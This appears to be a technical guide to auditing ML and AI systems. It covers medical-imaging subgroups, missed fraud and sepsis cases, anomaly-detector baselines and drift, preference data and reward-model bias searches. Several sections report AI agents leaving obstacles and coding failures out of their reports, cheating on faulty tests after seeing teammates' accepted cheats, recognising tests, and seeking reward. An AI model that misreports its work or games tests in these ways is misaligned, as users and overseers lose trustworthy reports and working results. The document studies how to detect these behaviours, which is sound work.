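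The records often don't contain the distinction that matters. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a "lung cancer" label that covers both solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge. A classifier could do well on the label as a whole and still miss one of these kinds of tumour.

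The researchers measured such gaps in three ways. *Schema completion* adds the missing subtypes to the labels so the auditor can measure errors on each. *Error auditing* means looking through the classifier's mistakes for something they have in common. *Algorithmic measurement* uses software to group the images without labels. Performance on clinically important subgroups differed by up to 20%, and even simple grouping methods helped find the differences.

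An auditor can cluster cases that have the same correct label by the classifier's activations, then compare the clusters' error rates. People then look at the clusters with the highest error rates and try to work out what the cases in each one share. Some clusters, particularly small ones, will have high error rates by chance, so the auditor should retest the suspected feature on new cases.

Clustering a model's activations can miss failures related to differences the model has learned to ignore. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to disregard variation that doesn't help with its task. If a classifier has learned to disregard differences between X-ray machines, its activations may not separate the images by machine, even if it makes more mistakes on images from one machine. The auditor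 can reduce this problem by clustering on something the classifier did not compute, such as the amount of fine detail in each image or the activations of an unrelated model.

Existing records are a poor substitute for this search. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that medical-imaging failures often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic groups, which don't always match the information developers have. Without such information, Ravuru and Srivastava found patterns for toxic comments that picked out six of the eight identities but missed "male" and "female".

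### Checking the cases a system dismissed

Error rates within groups are only as accurate as the labels used to calculate them. For example, a fraud team investigates payments that a detector flags and rarely looks at the rest. It can correct false alarms, but missed fraud stays in the records as legitimate and can distort the next round of training.

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the dismissed cases. Suppose a system dismissed 200,000 cases, and reviewers check 1,000 of them and find four that it should have flagged. That rate suggests 800 missed cases in total, but because it is based on only four cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 220 to 2,040.

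Suppose reviewers also confirmed 1,200 true cases among those the system flagged. The share it catches is then 1,200 / (1,200 + missed cases):

| | Missed cases | Share of true cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 220 | 85% |
| Best estimate | 800 | 60% |
| High end of the range | 2,040 | 37% |

An auditor with these results can't say whether the system catches most true cases or only about a third. Reviewer mistakes add to the uncertainty. If reviewers wrongly flag one in every 500 sound cases, they will produce about two false finds in a sample of this size, which could be half of the four finds. A second reviewer should check every find, and neither reviewer should know what the system decided.

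Many systems give each case a score and flag those above a threshold. If missed cases are often just below it, the auditor can learn more by checking more heavily there. Suppose 720 of the 800 missed cases are among the 20,000 dismissed cases closest to the threshold, and the other 80 are scattered among the remaining 180,000. The auditor checks 500 cases from each group. Each missed case found near the threshold then represents 20,000/500 = 40 missed cases, and each one found elsewhere represents 180,000/500 = 360.

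With the same 1,000 checks, the standard error of the estimate falls from about 400 missed cases to about 240. The usual approximation gives a range of roughly 330 to 1,270 missed cases, so the system catches between 49% and 78%. Purely random sampling would need about 2,800 checks to be as precise.

That calculation assumes the auditor is right about where the missed cases are. This assumption is risky because a system that relies on a shortcut may give a true case a very low score. The 500 checks far from the threshold have an 80% chance of finding nothing, and even then that part could still contain about 1,080 missed cases. The auditor should therefore keep a good share of the checks for low-scoring cases and report the limit for that part separately.

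### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can often measure missed cases more directly, because they keep treating patients whether or not the software raises an alert. In 2021, Wong and colleagues used this fact to test the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from the health-records company Epic, and hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it.

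The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that a sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63, caught 33% of sepsis cases and was right in 12% of its alerts, which was worse than earlier reports had suggested. At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would miss 67 and raise about 240 false alarms. A hospital that reviewed only the alerts would have noticed the false alarms but not the missed cases.

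One hospital's result may not apply to another. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version of the sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Many evaluations of such models use only each patient's highest score during the stay. Unless evaluators exclude scores produced after doctors recognised the sepsis, this method can count a warning that came too late as a success.

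Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same weights everywhere, while the second trains on local data and uses a newer definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92.

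This is a large improvement in ranking patients, but the number of cases a hospital misses also depends on where it sets its alert threshold. Results varied widely between institutions, and most alerts were still false. The study recommends that hospitals test the model locally and silence some alerts to reduce the burden on staff. Silenced alerts are dismissed cases too, so an auditor should include them in the sample.

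### Obstacles an agent leaves out of its report

An AI agent can notice a problem and still leave it out of its report. For example, it may write a neat sales summary without mentioning that the June file was missing.

An auditor can test whether an agent reports obstacles by planting one. The auditor takes a task that the agent normally completes and breaks something the task depends on, perhaps by deleting a file or switching off a tool. After the run, the auditor checks the log to confirm that the agent met the obstacle. A reviewer then reads only the final report, as a user would, and judges whether it discloses the obstacle and the work left undone.

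Suppose the agent met the obstacle in 160 of 200 runs and didn't mention it in the reports for 24 of those 160. The omission rate is 24/160, or 15%. Dividing by all 200 runs would give 12%, which understates how often the agent omitted an obstacle it had met. The auditor should also run the task without the obstacle, because an agent that reported a problem every time would have a 0% omission rate on the version with it.

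OpenAI uses a simple version of this test. It gives a model a task that normally requires a web search, disables the search tool, and counts how often the final message omits that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays the same finding from the system card. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a news report that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but doesn't know which model it was compared with. "Twice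 as likely" could also mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%, and the second would matter far more to a user.

Instructions can change the result considerably. OpenAI says instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce GPT-6.2's omissions. It ran the GPT-6 Astra tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception. An auditor should run the planted-obstacle tests with the instructions that users get. If other companies build on the model without those instructions, the auditor should also test it without them.

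A model may also report a planted obstacle more faithfully than a real one if it recognises the test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this test awareness than GPT-6 Astra did. As a partial check, the auditor can search live logs for missing files and tool failures that occurred in ordinary use, then read what the model reported afterwards.

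## Checking what the system treats as normal

An anomaly detector that receives every reading can still miss a fault if its baseline already includes that fault. It then gives the faulty reading a low anomaly score and raises no alarm, so the dashboard shows no problem.

Builders either fit a baseline once, to a fixed set of past data, or let it update as new data arrive. An alarm sounds when an observation is further from the baseline than a set threshold. A fault can look normal if it was in the original training data, if it grew slowly enough for an updating baseline to follow it, or if operators kept dismissing its alarms until somebody raised the threshold.

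### Faults in the first training data

Suppose a fraction ε of the training records contain undetected faults. The detector then learns the mixture

(1 − ε) × (normal records) + ε × (faulty records)

instead of the normal records alone. According to *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, researchers usually study values of ε up to 20%, and the median share of anomalies in 57 benchmark datasets was 5%.

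Even a small share of attack records in the training data can make a detector much worse at finding attacks. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added attack records to the supposedly normal training data from a water-treatment test plant and compared 11 detectors. When the added records amounted to 1% of the normal ones, the F1 score of one detector, local outlier factor (LOF), fell from 0.876 to about 0.398. LOF judges a record by how closely packed the records around it are, so a new attack looks normal if the training data already includes similar attacks.

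Four methods that rely on broader summaries of the data lost at most 0.068, even with 10% contamination. But they scored only 0.73 to 0.81 on clean data, so a buyer who compared detectors on clean data alone would probably have chosen one that loses more under contamination. These figures come from one plant, and the researchers set every threshold using clean, labelled data, which an operator with a contaminated archive may not have. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) found a similar pattern on other data. A nearest-neighbour method that led the existing detectors on clean data lost 11 points of AUC under contamination, and LOF lost 17.

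At worst, a detector can rate a known fault as more normal than a sound item. PatchCore stores features of its training images and measures how far each new image is from them. In the *Post-Hoc Adjustment* experiments, its AUC on one set of product photographs was 0.27 with 10% contamination of the training data, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The contaminating images were also in the test set, so PatchCore had stored some of the defects it was supposed to find.

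To check a baseline, the auditor draws a random sample of its records and compares them with evidence the detector never used, such as repair logs or later breakdowns. If 1% of the records are faulty, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor can then remove the suspect records, retrain the detector and see whether it now flags confirmed faults it previously missed. Each type of fault needs its own test because faulty records in the baseline mainly hide faults of a similar kind, as *IMPACT* (2026) explains.

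Software can suggest which records to examine. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, train a network to reproduce each record and track how much its reproductions fluctuate over the first ten rounds of training, when those of anomalous records tend to fluctuate more. Removing the records with unusual fluctuations improved F1 by 11.2% on average. But the method can discard up to a tenth of the normal records, flags some records even in clean data, and works poorly when contamination is heavy. People should check the flagged records before deleting them, since some may reflect a rare but legitimate way of running the plant.

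### A fault that grows slowly

Many detectors update their baselines to keep up with seasons, wear or new customers. A common rule moves the baseline a fraction *a* of the way towards each new value. If *x*ₜ is the value on day *t* and *b*ₜ is the baseline after that day, then

*b*ₜ = *b*ₜ₋₁ + *a*(*x*ₜ − *b*ₜ₋₁)

The detector compares each value with the previous baseline, so it sees a gap of *g*ₜ = *x*ₜ − *b*ₜ₋₁. Now suppose a fault raises the value by *d* every day. Each day the baseline closes a fraction *a* of the gap and the fault adds *d*:

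*g*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *a*)*g*ₜ + *d*

The gap stops growing when these two amounts are equal, at *g* = *d*/*a*.

With *a* = 0.05 and a daily rise of *d* = 0.2, the gap between the value and its baseline settles at 4. An alarm set at a gap of 5 never sounds, although after 100 days the value has risen by 20 and the baseline by about 16. An alarm set at *h* misses any steady rise slower than *a* × *h* a day, or 0.25 in this example. An auditor can calculate this limit from *a* and *h* without running the system, then ask the engineers which faults develop more slowly.

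Real readings are noisy, so the alarm might sound occasionally. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap would exceed 5 about once every six weeks, usually for a single day. Operators could easily dismiss such an alarm as a glitch.

A fixed reference set catches this fault. The auditor keeps records from a period that people have confirmed was sound and never updates them. Against that reference, the rise passes 5 on day 26. The cost comes when the world has properly changed. Suppose the plant installs a stronger pump and the value jumps by 20 for good reason:

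| Baseline | Fault rising by 0.2 a day | Legitimate jump of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | First alarm on day 26 | Alarms every day until somebody replaces the reference |
| Updating, *a* = 0.02 | First alarm on day 35 | Alarms for 69 days |
| Updating, *a* = 0.05 | No alarm | Alarms for 28 days |

If the jump were a fault, the last column would be the same. The faster-updating detector would stop raising alerts after four weeks, even though the fault was still there.

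Ardic and Koyuncu (2026), in *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?*, simulated radio receivers that use this update rule with *a* = 0.015. When an unauthorised transmitter came on for 800 readings, the alarm stopped after about 150. Pausing the updates during suspicious readings kept the alarm on, but the true background kept drifting, and the detector needed about 306 readings to recover afterwards. Pausing did not help against a transmitter that increased its power gradually over 1,200 readings. The rise never looked suspicious enough to trigger a pause, and every version of the detector came to treat the signal as background.

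Another approach is to add up small gaps instead of judging each one separately. The CUSUM test keeps a running total,

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ − *k*)

where *k* allows for ordinary variation, and sounds an alarm when the total gets too large. With *k* = 1, a gap of 4 adds 3 to the total every day, so the slow fault soon becomes visible. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) identifies gradual drift as a case that favours such tests. They need careful tuning, though. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), which monitored a learned model's prediction errors, CUSUM had a false positive rate above 95% with no drift at all, because the errors were less steady than the test assumes.

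### Telling harmful drift from harmless drift

A fixed reference shows that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) found that practitioners easily detected shifts in their data but struggled to tell technical failures from harmless changes, and often had to ask experts in the field.

*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending anomaly decisions after a change in operating conditions and retraining the detector on data from the new conditions. This stops the false alarms caused by the change, but if the change was a fault, the retrained detector will treat that fault as normal. Before retraining, somebody should confirm that the new conditions are sound, using evidence from outside the detector, such as a physical inspection.

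Researchers increasingly judge drift by its effect on errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if it makes the system perform excessively worse than it did under normal conditions. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) sets the limit at the largest fall in accuracy that chance could plausibly explain,

Δ = √(ln 20 / *N*)

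for *N* labelled cases and 95% confidence. With 1,280 cases, the limit is 4.8 percentage points. By this standard, a large shift in one income dataset was harmless, and accuracy actually improved.

With only 200 labelled cases, the limit would be about 12 points, so the auditor may judge the system "harmless" only because the sample was too small to reveal the harm. Accuracy is also a poor measure for anomaly detectors, because faults are usually too rare to affect it much. The auditor should measure the share of faults caught and the rate of false alarms.

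### Agents that learn what is acceptable from each other

An AI agent can pick up a norm from its surroundings without any change to its weights. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on harmless choices, such as whether to return an identification number as a number or as text. In a project with no relevant examples, all four preferred the same options. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, they followed it in 359 of 360 trials. Teams usually want agents to follow existing code, but the agents may also copy its shortcuts.

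*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied such shortcuts in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and asked agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' code, which labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

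A separate experiment measured the effect of a single example more directly by varying only the number of accepted cheats in the file. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% of agents cheated when the file contained no accepted cheat and 96% when it contained one. The same change took GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58% and the older GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%. Luna's high starting rate is probably due to a sentence telling agents that code passing the tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat.

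Adding a note to the file that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect seems to have been limited to the original conversation.

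Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, used only programming problems with one faulty test, and ran about 80% of the agents on Luna. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, ran Anthropic's Claude Code 200 times on a small project, and no run copied an approved shortcut. The 80 runs that had the shortcut in their code all left it there, but Mawer had asked only for a fix to a failing test. These results fit Vaid's for Claude Opus 5.5, but they are weak evidence about other companies' agents because Mawer used only Claude models.

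The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how an agent found the first cheat by itself. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found false proofs.

An auditor can test for this by giving an agent the same task in two copies of its workspace, one with an accepted violation and one without. The auditor should also search the real workspace for existing violations. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) examined written rules for coding agents and found that the code already violated most of the broken rules when they were written.

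Clear instructions can override a bad precedent. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a rule that explicitly took priority over existing code succeeded in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 38 of 60 for a code example alone. But Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule, perhaps because obeying it meant failing the test.

### What operators come to accept

People's standards can shift too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term *normalisation of deviance* in her 1996 book about NASA, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, as Segal notes in *Diane Vaughan*. The term describes how people depart from a safety rule without anything bad happening, and do so often enough that the departure becomes their new standard. The programmer Simon Willison relays an argument by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that companies are doing this with language models by treating unreliable and sometimes manipulated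 outputs as dependable. Rehberger's argument is an analogy and doesn't measure how common the problem is.

Alarm records can show a shift in what is treated as normal. Operators dismiss an alarm that proved harmless last time, and eventually somebody raises the threshold to reduce interruptions. Some systems always flag a fixed share of cases, which has the same effect when faults become more common. If a detector flags the top 1% of cases and faults spread to 3%, it misses at least two thirds of the faults while producing as many alarms as before. The auditor should list every threshold change with its date and reason, run current data at the original threshold, and have people check a sample of dismissed alarms.

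### Separating the model from its operators

A missed fault may be due to the model, the threshold or the people who respond to alarms. To find out which, the auditor needs a stored copy of the original model and a set of confirmed faults mixed with sound cases. For 100 faults, the (invented) results might look like this:

| Setup | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| Original model, original threshold | 90 |
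| Current model, original threshold | 70 |
| Current model, current threshold | 55 |
| Current model and threshold, followed by action from operators | 35 |

Changes to the model account for 20 of the lost faults, the higher threshold for 15 and operators' dismissals for 20. Rebuilding the baseline would address only the 20 lost to changes in the model.

Retraining can change the scale of the scores, so the original threshold may become more or less strict. If it does, the auditor should test the current model at the threshold that produces as many false alarms on the sound cases as the original model did. The auditor should also mix the test cases into the operators' ordinary work, since operators may take more care if they know somebody is checking.

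An auditor can repeat an AI agent's task in a fresh conversation and a clean workspace. If the violation disappears, the agent was probably copying bad examples from the original conversation or workspace, and removing them may be enough. If the violation recurs, the auditor should examine the instructions and the model's training.

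## Examining the reward signal and the preference data

A fault that recurs in a fresh conversation and a clean workspace probably comes from training. If a language model was trained on human judgements, an auditor can look for the source of the fault in the preference data, the reward model trained on that data, and the way the finished model responds to its grader. Reading the data takes little computing power, so it makes sense to start there. Testing the reward model takes many queries, and testing the finished model requires permission to train copies of it, which outsiders rarely have.

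### What the raters' choices contain

Preference data typically consists of prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one a person chose. A reward model trained on this data learns to predict the choices without explaining them. An auditor who suspects that raters reward flattery can count the flattering answers among those chosen, but this method finds only preferences that someone has thought to look for.

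Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, describe a method that needs no list of suspects:

1. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other gives the difference between the answers, *e*_A − *e*_B.
2. A sparse autoencoder learns 32 features from these differences. Only about four are active in an average pair, since two answers usually differ in only a few ways.
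3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model then marks which answer shows more of the described feature in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.
4. A regression estimates how each feature is related to the raters' choices.

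The regression is

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

where *z*ⱼ is the value of feature *j* for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, βⱼ and γ are numbers fitted to the data. The function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability. Raters in many datasets favour longer answers, so without ℓ, any feature that tends to come with length would look popular.

Because βⱼ is hard to interpret directly, Movva and colleagues also report how much the predicted win rate changes when the feature is in one answer of a pair instead of the other, with length held constant. A change of −31 points means that the answer with the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other answer wins about 65.5%.

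They applied the method to seven public datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The table shows some results for three of them. LMArena is a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. HH-RLHF is an older collection of ratings from Anthropic, and Community Alignment contains conversations that raters were asked to base on their values.

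| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
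| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |

To check whether raters disliked refusals only because chatbots refuse too much, the researchers read the LMArena pairs in which the feature was strongest. In these pairs, one answer had correctly refused a toxic request, the other often contained unsafe material, and the raters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. The preference for sexual content remained after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

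HH-RLHF's raters, by contrast, preferred answers that deflected unethical requests. The datasets also conflict on tone. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on LMArena and Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine several datasets, and a reward model trained on such a mixture receives contradictory signals. An auditor should therefore run the regression on each dataset separately before analyzing the mixture.

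Raters within a dataset disagree too. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs rather than bulleted lists was the least popular feature. Yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs, and a model trained on the average preference would give those raters lists.

Preference data can't reveal anything about a feature that never varies within a pair. If both answers always flatter the user, the votes contain no information about flattery. Movva and colleagues show that which features vary depends heavily on where the answers come from. Raters for the Community Alignment and PRISM datasets received the same instructions. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and those answers differ mainly in content. The first three steps of the method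 don't use the votes, so a developer can check for such gaps before paying anyone to rate the answers.

The 32 features don't account for all the preferences that influence raters' choices, and an unwanted preference could be among those they miss. On average they predicted choices with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data and 0.5 for guessing. That is about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The features do seem to reflect real reasons, though. Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% that matched at least one of four inactive features picked at random.

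Sycophancy may be particularly easy to miss because the embeddings cover only the answers, not the prompts, and "Yes, you're right" is sycophantic only if the user is wrong. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt didn't improve their predictions, perhaps because answers often imply what the user asked. Even so, an auditor worried about sycophancy should test for it directly.

An auditor of a recommender can run a similar regression on pairs of items that users saw together, treating the click as the choice. The regression should also control for position on the page, because people tend to click what they see first.

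### Why a correlation is enough to teach a habit

Movva and colleagues caution that their features may not cause the raters' choices. A reward model can still learn these features, because it is trained to predict the raters' labels, and any feature that helps predict them lowers the loss.

Suppose raters care only about accuracy, and each pair they compare contains one accurate and one inaccurate answer, so they always choose the accurate one. Suppose also that 70% of accurate answers have headings and 40% of inaccurate ones do, perhaps because better chatbots also format their work more neatly. Among pairs where only one answer has headings, that answer wins 78% of the time. If headings are easier for a reward model to detect than accuracy, it may give points for headings, and a language model trained on its scores can then get higher scores by adding headings to wrong answers.

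The sustainability result probably arose in a similar way. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because about 75% of Community Alignment's raters describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject itself, even when it is relevant to the question.

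To find out what raters actually respond to, the auditor has to show them counterfactual pairs, such as the same answer with and without headings. The raters in the invented example would choose each version in such a pair about half the time.

An auditor can also test whether particular labels caused a reward model's behavior. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena data and found that it chose correctly in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would give 25%. They then reversed the raters' choice in the 1,000 examples where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other kinds of test. Those labels were therefore a cause of the problem, but the retrained model still failed more than half of the safety tests, so it clearly had other faults.

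Preference data can distort an evaluation as well as a training run. LMArena's votes also produce a widely used ranking of chatbots. When the researchers reversed the same kind of vote in LMArena's data, 16 of 30 models gained or lost at least 50 points in the ranking.

### Testing the reward model

A reward model can have preferences that its training data wouldn't lead anyone to expect, and many developers use reward models whose training data they have never examined. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for such preferences using only the model's inputs and scores. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model then ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

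Their method relies on counterfactual pairs of answers. A language model edits an answer to add a feature *A*, such as a closing "Hope this helps!", while changing as little else as possible. The researchers then calculate two quantities across many prompts:

R(*A*) = average of [score with *A* − score without *A*]

J(*A*) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the answer with *A*

Ties count as half in J(*A*). The judge is another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for people. The researchers call a feature a bias if R(*A*) is above zero and J(*A*) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model favors the feature and the judge doesn't.

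The search for features starts with 20 topics, from Python debugging to conspiracy theories. For each topic, a language model writes user requests and six open models answer them. Another language model receives several answers to the same request and their scores, and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring answers. The program measures R and J for each proposed feature, keeps the most promising and generates variations on them. After five rounds, it has tried 320 features per topic.

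The researchers then repeated the measurements on new prompts with three editing models from different companies, so that an effect specific to one editor would be less likely to pass. They also removed duplicates and features they thought people wouldn't mind. This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. Ten passed a last test on unseen prompts, with statistically significant results for both the reward model and the judge.

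One search, on questions about the assistant's political opinions, led to a feature that nobody would have been likely to put on a list. It began with a single sampled answer that happened to contain a typing error:

| Round | Feature | R(*A*) | J(*A*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than usual between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
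| 3 | Three spaces after each word instead of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model correctly scored answers lower when they had spelling errors or doubled words, but scored them higher when they had extra spaces. Reward scores have no natural unit, but for this kind of model, a difference *d* between two answers corresponds to a predicted probability of σ(*d*) that a person would choose the higher-scoring one. A difference of 0.41 therefore predicts that people would choose the triple-spaced answer 60% of the time, while the judge chose it in 3% of pairs. The same preference appeared in many, but not all, of the other topics that called for ordinary conversational text.

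Another search used questions about plausible events that never happened. It found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers containing a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader problem, so they wrote their own feature to test the effect of including specific, false details about the event. These details raised the score by 2.52 on average, equivalent to a predicted preference of about 93%, while the judge preferred the answers with invented details in only 15.6% of pairs. Because the automatic search had found only one instance of a more general and more serious fault, an auditor should read the pairs behind each result and test broader descriptions by hand.

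A bias can also appear in only one kind of request. Across a broad mixture of prompts, Skywork-V2-8B favoured only one of seven formatting features, bold text. When users asked how to do everyday tasks, it also strongly favoured lists. An audit that averaged over all prompts would have missed the preference for lists.

The search found nothing in 13 topics, but that isn't strong evidence that the reward model is sound there. To see what the method misses, Wang and colleagues planted preferences in a reward model and checked whether the proposal step detected them. It often did, even when random noise was much larger than the planted effect. It did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the relevant feature, because there was then little contrast between them. Variations in later rounds can partly compensate, as they did with triple spaces.

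A language model may not learn every bias of the reward model that scores it. If the reward model favors triple spaces but the language model never writes them, training has nothing to reinforce. The auditor should check whether a feature the reward model favors appears more often in the finished model's answers than it did before reinforcement learning. Sometimes it does. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts how a reward for a "Nerdy" personality led ChatGPT to bring up goblins.

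### When the judge has biases of its own

The judge won't catch a bias that it shares with the reward model. Wang and colleagues expected any sufficiently capable and well-behaved model to serve as the judge, because the biases they found are plainly undesirable. This may be true of triple spaces and invented facts. But if the judge and the reward model both rate confident answers too highly, J(*A*) will be above 0.5, and the search will treat the preference for confidence as legitimate and discard it, so no human reviewer will see it.

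The opposite error, in which the judge penalizes a feature that people like, is easier to catch because the feature will appear on the list of biases and a person can remove it. The researchers did check for this, but people may disagree about what belongs on the list. Their 17 candidates include suggesting that a user speak to a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing them distress. The judge may have treated this as condescending, but many people would consider it good advice.

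People should therefore compare a sample of the pairs without knowing which answer has the feature or what the judge decided. The sample should include features the judge approved of, because a shared bias would be among those. With 200 comparisons per feature, the 95% margin of error is at most about 7 points. That is enough to confirm a preference as strong as the judge's 15.6%, but not to distinguish a feature people choose 47% of the time from one they don't care about.

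The editing models can introduce errors too. In one case, only 77% of the rewritten answers clearly had the intended feature. Such failures usually make a bias look weaker than it is, while an edit that also changes something else can create a false appearance of bias.

Earlier researchers mostly tested reward models for features chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues cite one study that edited answers along 15 prewritten attributes. A fixed list makes it easy to compare reward models or check a model's next version, while an open search can find features that aren't on the list. An auditor can search first, then add the confirmed findings to the fixed tests.

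When a reward model favours a feature, the preference data can help show why. If the raters' choices favour the same feature, the reward model probably learned the preference from them, and collecting more choices of the same kind won't remove it. If the choices don't favour it, the auditor should look at other influences on the reward model, such as the language model it started from.

### Whether the trained model follows its grader

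Training with an unbiased reward model can still produce a reward-seeking model, which is hard to tell from a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. If the model's behaviour shifts to match the new belief, the belief was influencing it. The test measures behaviour, so it works even if the model never mentions graders in its written reasoning.

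The researchers tried the simplest way to give a model such a belief, stating it in the prompt, but the models often recognised that they were being tested. One said that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. This looks like good behaviour but is reward-seeking. The researchers therefore trained models further on invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, written as if the belief were true. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, because the model being trained might just copy the example.

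#### The grader gap

Teaching a model what one party prefers isn't enough to show whether it is trying to please that party. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers one style of code and starts writing in that style. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users probably like the style too. When the researchers tested models they had trained to please one particular party, this second kind of reasoning hid which party it was. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must support EU law.

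To rule this out, the researchers train two copies of the model on opposite stories. In the first copy's documents, the grader *G* prefers a feature *f* and another party *D*, such as the users, prefers its opposite. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The *grader gap* is

R(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers not-*f*) − R(*G* prefers not-*f*, *D* prefers *f*)

where R is the share of outputs that have the feature. Suppose the first copy uses *f* in 70% of its outputs and the second in 40%. The gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero. Any general liking for *f* affects both copies and cancels out.

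A share that is already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further. To compare gaps across tasks, the researchers therefore convert each share *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), before subtracting. In this example, the gap is 0.85 − (−0.41), or about 1.25.

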